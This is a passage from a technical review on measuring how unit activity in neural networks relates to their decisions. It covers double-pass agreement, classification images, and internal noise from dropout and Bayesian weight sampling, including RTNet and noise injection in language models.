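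The rate of agreement gives an estimate of the amount of internal noise. Let k be the standard deviation of the internal noise in d divided by that of the external noise. Because only the external noise repeats, the values of d on the two passes have a correlation of 1/(1 + k²). If both kinds of noise are normally distributed and the choices are equally frequent,

agreement = ½ + (1/π) · arcsin( 1/(1 + k²) )

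Agreement is 1 when there is no internal noise, 0.67 when the two kinds are equally variable, and close to 0.5 when internal noise dominates. Neri puts k at about 1.3 on average, based on more than 400 estimates from different tasks, stimuli and observers. The formula gives an agreement of 0.62 for that k, but it leaves out the signal that most experiments add to the noise, which pushes both responses towards the same answer. If the signal is strong enough for people to be right on 75% of trials, the same k gives an agreement of about 0.71, close to the rate Neri describes.

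Internal noise also limits how well a person's individual responses can be predicted from the stimuli. If agreement between passes is 75%, even a perfect model of how the person uses the stimulus will predict between 75% and 85% of them, depending on how the uncertainty is spread over the stimuli.

A fixed network has k = 0 and gives the same answer whenever an item is repeated. Its agreement score is still worth checking, because anything less than perfect would reveal a source of randomness the experimenter had overlooked, such as dropout left on or a server that groups requests differently. Networks with deliberate internal noise can score lower. RTNet, for example, samples its weights at random, so it may give different answers to a repeated image.

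However, high agreement has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. An observer who gives one answer 90% of the time, regardless of the stimulus, will agree with themselves on 82% of items. Wang and Wilson (2026) accounted for this in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, a study of people choosing between two slot machines. Before each choice, players saw four payouts from the machines. Every game appeared twice, several minutes apart, and the players did not know that the payouts were repeated.

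If choices had depended only on the payouts, they would have matched every time a game was repeated. With purely random variation, they would have differed at a rate of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the machine with the lower average payout. The actual rate was between zero and this value. Wang and Wilson then fitted a model with two noise terms, one that kept its value when a game was repeated and one that took a new value. The repeatable term accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%.

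That leaves up to 86% for random noise, but both figures are bounds. The second noise term includes anything that changed between the two plays, such as where the player looked or what they remembered from earlier games, even if the change followed strict rules. When Wang and Wilson tested their method on simulated players, it also underestimated the repeatable noise by about a third.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, used prediction to address the same question. People's choices in this task become more variable when they have more choices ahead of them (a longer horizon). If the extra variability followed rules that simple models had missed, a flexible neural network should have been able to learn them. In data from 1,392 participants, neural networks fitted the choices better overall, but long-horizon choices remained harder to predict than short-horizon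 choices. Luo and colleagues conclude that the added variability is substantially random.

### Templates for choices and units

Because experimenters have a complete record of the noise they added to the input, they can also work backwards from a response to the noise that preceded it, a method called reverse correlation. Its best-known product is the classification image. To compute one, the experimenter averages the noise samples from trials that ended in choice A and subtracts the average from trials that ended in choice B. Pixels that had no influence average out to about zero, and the remaining pattern estimates the template the observer uses to separate the two choices.

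In the three-unit network with noise of variance 1 on each input, the noise on trials ending in choice A averages 0.71 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. On trials ending in choice B, the averages are −0.71 and −0.36. The classification image is therefore (1.43, 0.71), which has the same two-to-one ratio as the gradient of d.

A spike-triggered average is a template for a single unit. For a neuron, it is the average stimulus before a spike. An artificial unit has no spikes, so the experimenter multiplies each noise sample by the unit's activation on that trial and averages the products. For the three units, this gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are their gradients. If the noise is larger but still normally distributed, the result is proportional to the unit's gradient averaged over the noisy images.

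For small, equal noise, a unit's CC is the cosine between its spike-triggered average and the classification image. If these two templates match, the unit therefore has a high CC, and the templates show which features are responsible.

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied both techniques to image classifiers. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then gave it a million images of noise and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits, although the network had classified most of the noise as 8.

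Borji and Lin tested how much these averages captured by using them as a classifier, assigning each real digit to the average with which it had the largest dot product. This classified 25.8% of digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 99.2% for the network itself. Averages from logistic regression, a simpler linear classifier, looked nothing like digits but classified 47.6% correctly. An average's resemblance to a familiar object is a poor guide to how well it describes the classifier. Reverse correlation recovers the linear part of a calculation, and much of what the convolutional network does is not linear.

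In another experiment, they tested the method on a known feature. They put a small cross in the corner of half the zeros in the training set, labelled those images as ones, and trained a new network. Its averages showed where the cross was, so the method can locate a feature that influences the network's choice. They also calculated spike-triggered averages for single units and report that the recovered filters matched the trained ones.

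The method worked much less well on networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Even with a million structured noise images, templates from the best of these networks had an accuracy of 0.18%, compared with 0.1% by chance. The network assigned none of the noise images to 564 of the categories.

### A network that ignores illusory edges

Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, used classification images to investigate which features a network relied on. They studied a figure made of four discs, each missing a wedge. People see a square between the discs, although its edges are not drawn. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look "fat" or "thin".

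Baker and colleagues retrained the final layer of AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, on 22,000 fat and thin shapes with real edges between the discs. They then ran 100,000 noisy trials each with and without real edges, lowering the contrast in each condition until the network was right on about 75% of trials. Noise around the discs influenced the network's answers in both conditions, but noise along the edges did so only when the edges were real. In an earlier experiment with people, noise in the empty space between the discs also influenced the answers. The network apparently did the task without filling in the missing edges.

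Because the network tended to answer "fat" too often, Baker and colleagues also correlated each pixel's noise with the continuous decision variable, which needs fewer trials. For a linear network with balanced choices, a classification image has a correlation of about 0.7 with the true template once the number of trials is 1.6 times the number of pixels. Their images had 227 by 227 pixels, so reaching that correlation takes about 81,000 trials using the choices and about 52,000 using the decision variable.

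The conclusion depends on the empty region having no influence, and reverse correlation, like CC, can miss a nonlinear influence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that preliminary analyses without the linear assumption gave similar results. They also note that people in the earlier experiment saw each figure for only half a second, a limit that networks don't have.

### What a matching template can establish

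Two systems can have similar templates without any connection between them. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021), people and networks judged whether noisy versions of one gender-neutral face were male or female. The classification image of VGG-Face, a network first trained to identify individuals, correlated at 0.73 with the one from 16 human observers. The similarity was mostly in coarse features and almost disappeared in fine detail. This similarity is evidence that the people and the network used similar information.

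*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) makes a similar comparison without templates. Qian and colleagues estimate one decision variable from recordings in a monkey's visual cortex and another from an image classifier, then correlate the two image by image. The correlation was lower for classifiers that were more accurate on a standard set of photographs. Here too, a high correlation would be a sign of shared sensitivity between separate systems. Shared sensitivity can also explain a high CC between a unit and a decision under input noise when both belong to one network, as with the unread copy r₃.

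A mismatch between a unit's template and the choice template is also inconclusive, because the unit may still affect the decision. Suppose r₁ = x₁, r₂ = x₂ − x₁ and d = r₁ + r₂. Noise on x₁ raises r₁ and lowers r₂ by the same amount, so d depends only on x₂. The first unit's template is therefore at right angles to the choice template, and its CC is 0. But its readout weight is 1, and removing it would change d whenever x₁ is not zero.

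The template may also describe the network's choices poorly. Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with AlexNet, which learned to judge gender with 89.3% accuracy but had a classification image unrelated to the human one (r = −0.04). They concluded that AlexNet relied on different information. However, when they used the templates to separate 26,902 real faces, AlexNet's template separated men from women weakly and in the wrong direction, with a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. A scrambled template gave a difference of 0.30, and VGG-Face's template gave 1.62. AlexNet must have used information in real faces that its template did not capture, so the low correlation with people may partly reflect the limits of the method.

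### How the choice of noise shapes the template

To reduce the number of trials, Duwell and Greenberg (2025), in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, replaced independent pixel noise with noise built from pieces of the task's own images. With simulated observers, this noise produced interpretable classification images within 1,000 trials, while such experiments usually need 5,000 to 10,000. The noise also affected which features stood out in the classification images, just as the larger disturbance to one unit in the three-unit network made that unit look more important.

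Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, covered parts of objects with random masks or changed the objects' structure at random. They trained a linear classifier on the activations in each layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and worked out which parts of the objects drove its answers. The middle layers reproduced the pattern of the rats' accuracy across changes in size, position and rotation. But the rats relied on the same parts of an object more consistently than the network did as the object's appearance changed, so matching accuracy did not mean that the network and the rats used the same features.

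Independent pixel noise can become highly structured inside a network. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) describes giving one white-noise image to each of eight vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and pass information between them. In the final layer, some feature directions formed smooth patterns across the image. These patterns could only have come from the networks, because the pixels were independent and the patches did not overlap. The study measured correlations across positions in one image, whereas a same-trial design measures them across trials. But the formula for Σ also implies that units with similar gradients will fluctuate together across trials, however random the pixels are, so an experimenter who adds independent noise to the input should not assume that the units' noise is independent.

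### Correct and incorrect trials with different images

Some studies compare trials on which the stimulus varies without added noise. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to recognise objects and then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Of the 37,632 units in its final feature layer, 3,601 responded to number regardless of the dots' size and arrangement, each most strongly to one number. Nasr and colleagues then trained a second, small network to judge from these units' responses whether two patterns had the same number of dots, and it was right 81% of the time.

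On error trials, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its value on correct trials. Number-selective neurons in monkeys had shown a similar drop, and Nasr and colleagues took the match as evidence that the units' tuning mattered for the task. The images in this comparison differed even though the number of dots was the same, and each error came from a particular pair of images that the fixed network would misjudge every time. The drop in the network therefore reflects differences between dot patterns, while in a monkey it may also include internal noise.

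The comparison also sorts trials by whether the answer was right, whereas CP sorts them by the answer the system gave. The second network's only input came from the number-selective units, so it had to depend on them as a group. The 91% figure adds little about any single unit. A later experiment by the same group provides more direct evidence. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) removed the units that responded most to empty images and found that the network became specifically worse at judging zero.

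## Dropout and randomly sampled weights as internal noise

People often give different answers to the same image. To make a fixed network do the same, an experimenter has to add randomness inside it by leaving dropout on after training, drawing new weights on every pass, or adding normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to the activations. These methods can rank the units differently, so the choice between them depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

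### Monte Carlo dropout

On each pass, dropout draws a new mask, the random pattern of units it sets to zero. If p is the dropout rate, the software divides the remaining activations by 1 − p to keep each unit's average the same. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping dropout on after training and running the network many times on one input. The average output serves as the prediction, and the spread indicates how uncertain it is. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout, after the general term for estimating a quantity from random samples.

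In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, then had them predict a value far outside the training period. With dropout off, a network returned an implausible value with no indication that it was uncertain. Predictions were still implausible with dropout on, but they varied enough between passes to show that they were unreliable.

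A same-trial design can use the same passes if the experimenter also records the units. In the original paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so p and 1 − p are swapped relative to the notation here.

### How dropout ranks the units

Let r be a unit's activation without dropout. On each pass, the masked activation is r/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. Its average is r, and its variance is

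var = r²/(1 − p) − r² = r² · p/(1 − p)

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation equals the size of the activation itself. At 0.1, it is a third of that.

A unit with an activation of zero therefore never varies, so its CP is 0.5 whatever its readout weight. This affects many units in networks whose activation function sets negative values to zero.

For the other units, the noise is independent, so CC is wᵢσᵢ / √(var d). The factor p/(1 − p) appears in every variance and cancels:

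CCᵢ = wᵢ|rᵢ| / √(w₁²r₁² + w₂²r₂² + … + wₙ²rₙ²)

With equal Gaussian noise on every unit, CC is proportional to the readout weight wᵢ alone, whereas with dropout it ranks the units by the size of their contribution to the decision variable, d. In the three-unit network, the activations are 1, 2 and 1 and the readout weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The first two units each contribute 1 to d, so dropout gives CCs of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, compared with 0.89, 0.45 and 0 under Gaussian noise.

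The Gaussian ranking shows which unit would move the decision most if every activation changed by the same small amount, while the dropout ranking shows which units account for the current value of d. In the customer-service model, the first unit contributes four times as much as the second to the difference between the two actions, and their CCs under dropout, 0.97 and 0.24, are also in a ratio of four to one.

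Cortical neurons fall between dropout and equal Gaussian noise. The variance of a neuron's spike count grows roughly in proportion to its average count, while dropout variance grows with the square of the activation and equal Gaussian noise has constant variance. Noise with variance proportional to activity would give the three units CCs of 0.82, 0.58 and 0.

Dropout has an advantage over brain recordings because the software draws each unit's mask independently, which makes every pass in effect a randomised experiment in removing units. The average d is higher by wᵢrᵢ/(1 − p) on passes that keep unit i than on passes that drop it. If only one layer has masks, a correlation between one of its units and the decision can't come from noise shared with a neighbour.

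Measuring CCs in a wide layer takes many passes. If 1,000 units contribute equally to a decision, each has a CC of about 0.03, and it takes roughly 9,000 passes to put that value three standard errors above zero. Researchers who use Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty often run 100 or fewer, which is enough to estimate the spread of the output but far too few to compare individual units in such a layer.

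### Why on/off masks upset the conversion to CP

The conversion from CC to CP assumes normal distributions, but a masked unit has only two possible values.

With a dropout rate of 0.1 in the three-unit network, r₁ is either 0 or 1.11 and r₂ is either 0 or 2.22. The decision variable d is 2.22 if the mask keeps both units, 1.11 if it drops one and 0 if it drops both. Only the first value is above the threshold of 2, so the network makes choice A on 81% of passes, even though d averages exactly 2. The first unit is on in every pass that ends in choice A. In passes that end in choice B, it is off 53% of the time and on 47% of the time. Counting ties as half, its CP is 0.53 + ½ × 0.47 = 0.76. The Gaussian formula, corrected for the uneven choices, gives 0.85.

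A wider layer solves only half of this problem. When hundreds of masked units contribute to d, their sum is close to normal, but each unit still has two values. If the choices are equally frequent and CC is small, the conversion becomes

CPᵢ ≈ ½ + √(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)) · CCᵢ

At a dropout rate of 0.5, CP is about 0.5 + 0.40 · CC, close to the Gaussian 0.5 + 0.45 · CC. At a rate of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.24 · CC, so a unit with the CC of an average MT neuron, 0.11, would have a CP of 0.53 instead of the Gaussian 0.55. CP is lower at this rate because in most pairs of passes, the mask keeps the unit both times, which makes the pair a tie.

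Replacing the mask with Gaussian noise avoids the problem. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) describes a version of dropout that multiplies each activation by a normally distributed number with a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). This noise has the same mean and variance as the on/off version, so it gives the same CCs, and the Gaussian conversion applies to a linear readout.

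### Noise on the weights

In a Bayesian neural network, training produces a probability distribution for each weight, typically a normal one with its own mean and standard deviation. A pass begins by drawing one value for every weight. Exact calculation of these distributions is impractical for a large network, so training usually adjusts an approximate distribution q to maximise

E[log p(data | weights)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

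The first term is high when weights drawn from q predict the training data well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior, the distribution assumed before training. With a broad prior, a weight tends to keep a wide distribution if its exact value matters little to the predictions, and to develop a narrow one if small errors in its value make the predictions worse.

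In a same-trial design, the position of the noisy weights matters because noise in the weights after a unit affects the choice but not the unit's activation. Suppose the three readout weights in the example each vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the activations stay at 1, 2 and 1. The variance of d is then 0.25 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 1.5, and half the passes end in each choice, but the activations don't vary, so every CP is 0.5. The third unit's weight is still zero on average but almost never exactly zero on a given pass, so the unit now affects individual choices even though its CP is 0.5.

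Noise on a unit's incoming weights changes the unit's activity and, if the unit is read out, the choice. In the example, each unit copies one input through a weight of 1. If each weight varies with a standard deviation of 1, the units' standard deviations are 1, 2 and 1, because each weight's noise is multiplied by its input. The CCs are again 0.71, 0.71 and 0. The unread third unit had a CC of 0.89 when the noise was on the input, but its CC is 0 here because its variability now comes only from its own weight, which doesn't affect the choice.

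This result depends on which weights receive noise. With two inputs and three units, the layer has six possible weights, three of which are zero. If the experimenter adds noise to all six, every unit has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, and the CCs become 0.89, 0.45 and 0.

| Source of noise | Relative SD of units 1, 2, 3 | CC of units 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Gaussian noise on the activations | 1, 1, 1 | 0.89, 0.45, 0 |
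| Dropout at any rate | 1, 2, 1 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| Variance proportional to activity | 1, 1.41, 1 | 0.82, 0.58, 0 |
| Equal noise on the three non-zero incoming weights | 1, 2, 1 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| Equal noise on all six incoming weights | 1, 1, 1 | 0.89, 0.45, 0 |
| Equal noise on the readout weights | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |

When a network learns its noise levels, training tends to reduce noise where the output is sensitive to it, so an important unit may fluctuate less than an unimportant one. If the readout weighted one unit twice as strongly as another, and training therefore gave it half the noise, both would have a CC of 0.71. A researcher comparing units in a Bayesian network should therefore report each unit's variance alongside its CC.

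Dropout can be described as noise in the units or in the weights. Gal and Ghahramani treat the masks as random weights, since dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. The network's output is the same under both descriptions, but the recorded activity of a unit may differ. In the example with a dropout rate of 0.1, the first unit has a CP of 0.76 if the experimenter records it after the mask, but before the mask it is constant and has a CP of 0.5. Experimenters who report unit–choice correlations under dropout need to say whether they recorded the units before or after the mask.

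### How noise becomes correlated in the next layer

Noise that is independent across the units of one layer can become correlated in the next, where units share inputs. Suppose a second layer has one unit that computes r₁ + r₂ and another that computes r₁ + r₃, and that the decision depends only on the first. With independent noise of variance 1 on the first layer, the shared fluctuation in r₁ gives the two sums a correlation of 0.5, so the second unit has a CC of 0.5 even though it doesn't affect the decision. With dropout on the first layer, the correlation is 0.32, because r₂ is more active than the others and adds more noise that the two sums don't share.

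Two units in the next layer generally have correlated noise when they receive input from the same noisy units through weights that don't cancel. Kingma and colleagues contrast this with independent noise on each connection, which makes the receiving units vary independently when the layer's input is fixed. Dropout scales all of a unit's outgoing connections by the same factor, so the units that receive them don't vary independently.

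With independent weight noise, the correlations still appear one layer later, because units there share inputs that now fluctuate. Standard Monte Carlo dropout has masks in many layers, so the activity of a unit deep in the network depends on its own mask and all the earlier ones. The unit can then have a high CP without influencing the decision, like the unread neurons in the simulation by Gu and colleagues. To measure the influence of units in one layer, it is cleaner to add noise to that layer alone and record the units immediately after the noise. Noise throughout the network is more suitable for studying how the whole system varies.

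### RTNet

*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) provides the most thorough comparison between a network with sampled weights and people. RTNet is a Bayesian version of AlexNet connected to a simple decision rule, and it produces response times as well as choices. It makes one decision as follows.

1. Draw a value for every weight, which yields one ordinary network.
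2. Run the image through that network to get a score for each possible answer.
3. Add the scores to a running total for each answer.
4. Stop if any total has reached the threshold, and give that answer. Otherwise, draw new weights and process the image again.

The number of passes is the model's response time. It averaged 6.5 and ranged from 1 to 35.

Sixty people viewed handwritten digits from 1 to 8 covered in visual noise and pressed a key to report which digit they thought each one was. There were 480 images, each shown twice. Some had more noise than others, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy in alternating blocks. Rafiei and colleagues gave the same task to 60 copies of RTNet, each trained from different starting values, and adjusted the image noise and decision thresholds so that the network's accuracy was close to people's.

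People changed their answer on 36% of the images, and RTNet on 20%. Double-pass agreement was therefore 64% for people and 80% for RTNet, but the earlier conversion from agreement to internal noise applies only to two-choice tasks. Both people and RTNet changed their answers more often when the digits were harder to see and when the instructions stressed speed. Three comparison networks, CNet, BLNet and MSDNet, also produce response times, but they have fixed weights and never changed an answer.

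This last result follows from the design of the networks, and Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured RTNet from the start. They note that adding noise to the weights of the other three networks would make their answers vary, but would probably reduce their accuracy more than it does RTNet's, because only RTNet averages over repeated passes. Difficulty and time pressure affect RTNet and people in similar ways, which is better evidence that RTNet resembles people because random weights alone do not guarantee these effects.

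The gap between 20% and 36% is less informative. Rafiei and colleagues showed that changing the variability of RTNet's weights could raise or lower its inconsistency, but they chose not to fit it to the human figure. Some human inconsistency comes from changes in attention and alertness and from the influence of previous trials, none of which RTNet includes. Tuning RTNet to 36% might therefore exaggerate one source of noise to make up for the missing ones.

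An early version of RTNet had the same amount of noise on every weight. This was too little for some connections and too much for others, and accumulating evidence often didn't improve accuracy. Training a Bayesian network solved the problem by fitting the noise to each weight. Another option was to add noise only to the final decision stage, but studies attribute most of people's inconsistency to earlier stages.

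Rafiei and colleagues suggest that noisy weights and noisy activations may not differ meaningfully in mechanism, because noisy weights produce noisy activations. That is reasonable for a model of behaviour, and their comparisons covered choices, response times and confidence. But the distinction matters when measuring CP, as the readout-weight example shows. Computing CPs from RTNet would also require a rule for combining a unit's activations over a varying number of passes. Averaging would reduce the noise more on slow decisions, which use more passes, than on fast ones.

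*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studies how people judge their own confidence, using the same trained networks and human data. It tests seven rules for turning RTNet's scores into a confidence rating from 1 to 4. The best rule uses the difference between the raw scores of the two leading answers, and beats the next best by about 12 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit where lower is better. In a task with eight answers, this difference would be a natural graded quantity to correlate with a unit's activity.

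Shekhar and colleagues list RTNet's low inconsistency as a limitation. The network is also slow to run, so they could adjust only the boundaries between confidence ratings for each person, and they set the network's accuracy to match the group average. Comparing the seven rules is still fairly safe because they all used the same network. But the results can't show whether lower internal noise makes one person more consistent than another.

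### Noise inside language models

Many recent language models were built without dropout, so an experimenter who wants internal noise has to add it. The experimenter then has to find a noise level that changes some answers without ruining the model's performance. The results also depend on whether the network encountered the noise in training, which the next section covers.

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran 19 small transformers 100 times each on 200 true-or-false items. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten were less accurate than with dropout off. Accuracy fell most in a version of RoBERTa specialised in answering questions, from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is about the level of guessing. GPT-Neo-125M had the same accuracy to three decimal places in all 100 runs, which suggests that the masks rarely changed its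 answers. Dropout at this rate would be useless for a same-trial design in either model, unless the experimenter found items close to the decision threshold.

Caiado and Hahsler also conclude that heavy dropout harms factual recall much more than reasoning. At a dropout rate of 0.6 throughout the network, average accuracy on the recall items fell from 79% to 53%, while accuracy on the reasoning items stayed near 50%. But 50% is chance with two possible answers, so the models could barely do the reasoning task even without dropout, and their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

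In one of their controls, the accuracy of the model ALBERT still varied from run to run with dropout supposedly off, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Some source of randomness had probably stayed on, possibly a separate dropout setting that the procedure missed. A double-pass test before adding any noise would reveal this randomness.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much noise larger models can tolerate. They applied dropout or Gaussian noise to the activations for one sentence in the prompt, in every layer of eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, then asked an easy question, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Accuracy stayed above 95% up to dropout rates of between 0.46 and 0.86, depending on the model. For Gaussian noise, the highest standard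 deviation that kept accuracy above this threshold ranged from 0.004 in one model to 0.27 in another, a factor of almost 70.

The variance formula helps explain this contrast. Dropout noise scales with the activations, so a given dropout rate causes roughly the same relative disturbance in any model. The relative standard deviations at the highest safe dropout rates differ by less than a factor of three. A fixed amount of Gaussian noise may be negligible in a model with large activations but overwhelming in one with small activations. Experimenters who use Gaussian noise should therefore report its size relative to the typical activation size in the layer.

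Another difficulty is that noise strong enough to change a decision may also act as information that influences the answer, particularly if the task is to judge whether something is unusual. When Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which it was, all eight models could reach an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. The models could also answer easy questions correctly at many of the same noise levels. Each model also had a lower noise level at which it could not identify the disturbed sentence, and staying below that level reduces this risk.

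Other researchers use the variation in a model's answers as a sign of error. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) added noise to layers 20 to 32 of Llama-2-7B-chat and had it answer 1,319 school mathematics problems ten times each. They set the temperature to zero, so the variation came from the added noise. The answers to a problem varied more when the most common answer was wrong.

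They then removed the noise and sampled the output tokens at a temperature of 0.5 instead. Across problems, the variability of answers under the two methods correlated at 0.58. The underlying correlation is probably higher, because ten answers give only a rough measure of variability. Still, combining the two methods separated wrong answers from right ones better than token sampling alone, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.72 to 0.76. Internal noise therefore seems to add some information to output sampling.

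This noise would need to be changed before it could be used to compare units. It is never negative, so it raises the average activation as well as adding variability. The method also adds the same random sample to every chosen layer, to stop separate samples from cancelling out. Units in the same position in different layers therefore receive identical fluctuations, so a unit that has no effect on the answer could appear to matter because its counterpart in another layer does.

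Weight noise can also represent damage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares a picture-naming model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language ability that usually follows a brain injury. The experiment multiplied weights by random factors, one layer at a time, and repeated each condition with 50 random seeds, for about 37 million naming attempts in total. The mildest settings lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while the most severe reduced it to between 10% and 25%. If the stated noise levels are standard deviations, even the lowest level reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. Each seed represents a different injury, so variation across seeds resembles variation between patients more than trial-to-trial variation within one person.

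### Neural noise or uncertainty about the weights

Random activations and weights can represent either neural noise, the momentary fluctuation of a single system, or uncertainty about the parameters, which arises because many sets of weights would fit the training data and training finds only one. The mathematics can be the same for both, but the meaning of a choice probability (CP) above 0.5 differs. If the randomness represents neural noise, the network tends to make choice A when the unit is more active than usual. If it represents parameter uncertainty, then among networks that could plausibly have come from the same data, those with a more active unit tend to make choice A.

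Gal and Ghahramani argue that the variability from dropout reflects uncertainty about the parameters. In their derivation, training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, and each mask selects one plausible set of weights. However, the review *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network whose activations are multiplied by random noise as a model of a Bayesian network rather than a real one, because the method never samples the parameters or tries to describe how uncertain they are.

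The variance formula gives another reason for doubt. Uncertainty about the weights should shrink as the training set grows, but at a fixed dropout rate the variance depends only on p and the activation. Kingma and colleagues partly address this by learning the dropout rates from the data. Liu and colleagues also describe their noise as a way of sampling plausible models, but they chose its strength by how well it detected wrong answers on separate validation data. Their results are good evidence that the variation predicts errors, but weaker evidence that it matches the real uncertainty about the weights.

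RTNet uses a distribution designed to represent parameter uncertainty as a substitute for neural noise. The RTNet paper acknowledges that noise in the activations would be closer to biology, since the brain's variability is thought to come from fluctuations in neural activity, and says noisy weights were chosen mainly because Bayesian networks were practical to train. The two interpretations also differ in when the noise is drawn. Liu and colleagues keep one noise sample for a whole answer, as if a single alternative model had written it. RTNet draws new weights on every pass, so a typical decision combines the outputs of six or seven different networks, which averages out much of the difference between them.

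## Noise present during training compared with noise added only at test

RTNet's weights fluctuated throughout training, so it adapted to that noise. Many language models were trained without internal noise, so they are not adapted to noise an experimenter adds later. Two networks that perform a task equally well without noise can therefore have different correlations between unit activity and choice when the same noise is added at test.

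### How training noise shapes the readout

The sensitivity of unit i is f′ᵢ/σᵢ, where f′ᵢ is the rate at which the unit's average activity changes with the stimulus and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its noise. The activity of a sensitive unit reveals a small change in the stimulus despite the noise.

The best linear readout makes the decision variable d as reliable as possible. It minimises the noise variance of d, wᵀΣw, while holding fixed the rate at which d changes with the stimulus, wᵀf′. The solution is

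w ∝ Σ⁻¹f′

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the noise is independent, each weight is proportional to f′ᵢ/σᵢ², so noisier units count for less.

Training can produce this readout because fluctuations in d add to the training error. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) gives the exact result for linear regression when every feature has independent noise of variance σ². The noise has the same effect as a penalty proportional to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This is the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. If the noise variances differ, the penalty multiplies each squared weight by the noise variance of its unit, so it is especially large for large weights on noisy units.

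With the best weights, the formula for CC becomes much simpler. Its numerator, (Σw)ᵢ, is proportional to f′ᵢ because Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that what remains is

CCᵢ = (f′ᵢ/σᵢ) / √(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′)

The numerator is the unit's own sensitivity, and the denominator is the sensitivity of the whole population under the best readout. The most sensitive units therefore have the highest CCs, whatever the pattern of noise correlations.

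### The same weights under different noise

Suppose two units have f′ = (1, 1), and a network learns to read them in the presence of independent noise with variances of 1 and 4. The best weights are (1, 0.25). The units' sensitivities are 1 and 0.5, and the population's is √1.25 ≈ 1.12. Dividing each unit's sensitivity by the population's gives CCs of 0.89 and 0.45, which have the same two-to-one ratio as the sensitivities.

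Suppose an experimenter tests this network with a noise variance of 1 on both units. The units are now equally sensitive, but the weights are still (1, 0.25), so the CCs become 0.97 and 0.24. A readout suited to the new noise would give both units a CC of 0.71. A researcher who knew only the test results could conclude that the network makes poor use of the second unit, although the weights are ideal for the training noise.

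When a network is trained without noise, any two weights with the same total produce the same d, so how the total is divided between the units depends on the training procedure. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent gives them identical updates, and they end up equal.

| Noise variances in training | Weights | Noise variances at test | Sensitivities at test | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 4 | 1, 0.5 | 0.89, 0.45 |
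| 1, 4 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.24 |
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.89 |
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |

In the third row, the less sensitive unit has the higher CC. In the last row, the CCs match the sensitivities perfectly, but only because the experimenter happened to add noise that suits equal weights. If the noise was absent during training, neither a match nor a mismatch between CCs and sensitivities is good evidence about what the network learned.

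Training noise can also change which units a network's readout uses. In the three-unit network, d = r₁ + 0.5r₂, and r₃, which has zero weight, is a copy of r₁. If the units had independent noise of variance 1 during training, splitting the weight on r₁ equally between r₁ and r₃ would lower the variance of d from 1.25 to 0.75. All three units would then have a weight of 0.5 and a CC of 0.58. Input noise would not favor this split, because r₁ and r₃ would fluctuate identically.

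### The pattern in brain data

Animals learn their tasks with their own neural noise present, so it is reasonable to ask whether their readout suits that noise. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that testing the prediction requires only each neuron's sensitivity, its CC, and the animal's sensitivity, so researchers can record the neurons one at a time without measuring Σ.

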